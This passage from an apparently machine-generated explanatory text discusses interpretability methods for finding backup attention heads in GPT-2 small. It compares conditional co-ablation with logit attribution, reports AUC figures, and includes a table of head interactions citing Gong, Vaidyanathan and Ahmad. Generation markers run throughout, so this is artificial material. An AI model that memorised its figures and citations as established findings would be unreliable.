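Conditional co-ablation can't find the primaries, so the analyst has to supply them. Leaving some out does little harm, as the AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three primaries and 0.97 with two. Adding unrelated heads does more harm. One extra head lowered the AUC to 0.92, and four lowered it to 0.74. In a less familiar circuit, it would therefore be safer to start with the one or two heads whose role is clearest.

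How well this would work elsewhere is hard to judge, because only GPT-2 small has documented backups to check against.

### One direction among many

Direct logit attribution to the margin tracks only the answer direction. Gong and colleagues measured what share of the energy (squared size) of each documented backup's effect lies along that direction. The share was below 1% for every backup and averaged 0.2%.

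The backups can still affect the answer with such a small share. Suppose a head raises Mary's logit by 0.1, lowers John's by 0.1, and changes the logits of 1,000 other tokens by 0.1 each. Ignoring the probability weights, the two names account for 0.02 of a total energy of 10.02, or 0.2%. The head still adds 0.2 to Mary's margin over John, about as much as an average backup does after the ablation.

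Attribution to the margin captures only a narrow part of what changes. The primary heads may also have been making names in general more likely. If a backup head took over this function, it would gain no attribution, but conditional co-ablation would detect the change.

Gong and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 artificial backups, varying how much of the backups' effect energy lay along the answer direction. When the share was 90%, a gradient score restricted to that direction found the backups with an AUC of 0.95. At 10%, its AUC fell to 0.59, while that of conditional co-ablation stayed at about 0.90. This pattern doesn't fully hold in the real model, where the share is far below 10% but the change in attribution still has an AUC of 0.971. Unlike the simulated labels, the documented labels for the real model were based on the answer direction.

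### Which backups respond

Results for the backups as a group can hide large differences between them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined the heads individually on 1,000 pairs of sentences. They ablated a head by replacing its output with the output it produced on a sentence with unrelated names. They also did the reverse, restoring one head's normal output in a run on the unrelated sentence.

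The two procedures can give very different results. Replacing 9.9's output in a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.29, but restoring it in the altered run raised the margin by 2.58. The difference, −2.28, is an interaction, the amount by which the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly to the changes, and show that it tends to be small when the two sentences are similar.

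Two groups of heads can interact as well. Their interaction is the loss from removing both, minus the loss from removing each alone. For the primaries and backups in Gong and colleagues' experiment it is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it between the three primaries and each backup separately, which gives the amount by which the backup's effect grows when the primaries are gone:

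| Backup | Effect with primaries working | Effect with primaries ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The effect is the drop in the margin when only the backup is ablated in that condition. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about 80% of the total change. Ahmad and colleagues also found that these two heads responded most among the documented backups their intervention could reach.

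Neither head resembles a primary in the intact model. Four backup heads do, but three of them (10.1, 10.10 and 9.0) hardly change when the primaries are disabled. These three seem to be additional name movers that help a little whether or not the primaries are working, so "backup" is a misleading name for them.

This doesn't rule out a rise in their attribution. The effects in the table include the responses of later components, so a head could write more towards "Mary" while later components compensated more for its removal. The kind of ablation also matters. Head 10.6 tripled its attribution under zero ablation and barely responded in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, but its effect rose by 0.10 here. Listing the attributions of all eight heads separately for each kind of ablation would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

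The largest response comes from head 10.7, which isn't a backup. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating 10.7 raised the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.27 once they had ablated the primaries, a change of 1.52, which is more than the eight backups' changes combined. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, 10.7 responded seven times as strongly as 11.2, and *Mechanistic Tomography* ranks the interaction between primaries and negative heads above the other group interactions it measured.

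Conditional co-ablation should rank head 10.7 near the bottom, unlike the ranking by change in attribution, because the size of the head's effect on the margin shrinks from 1.25 to 0.27.
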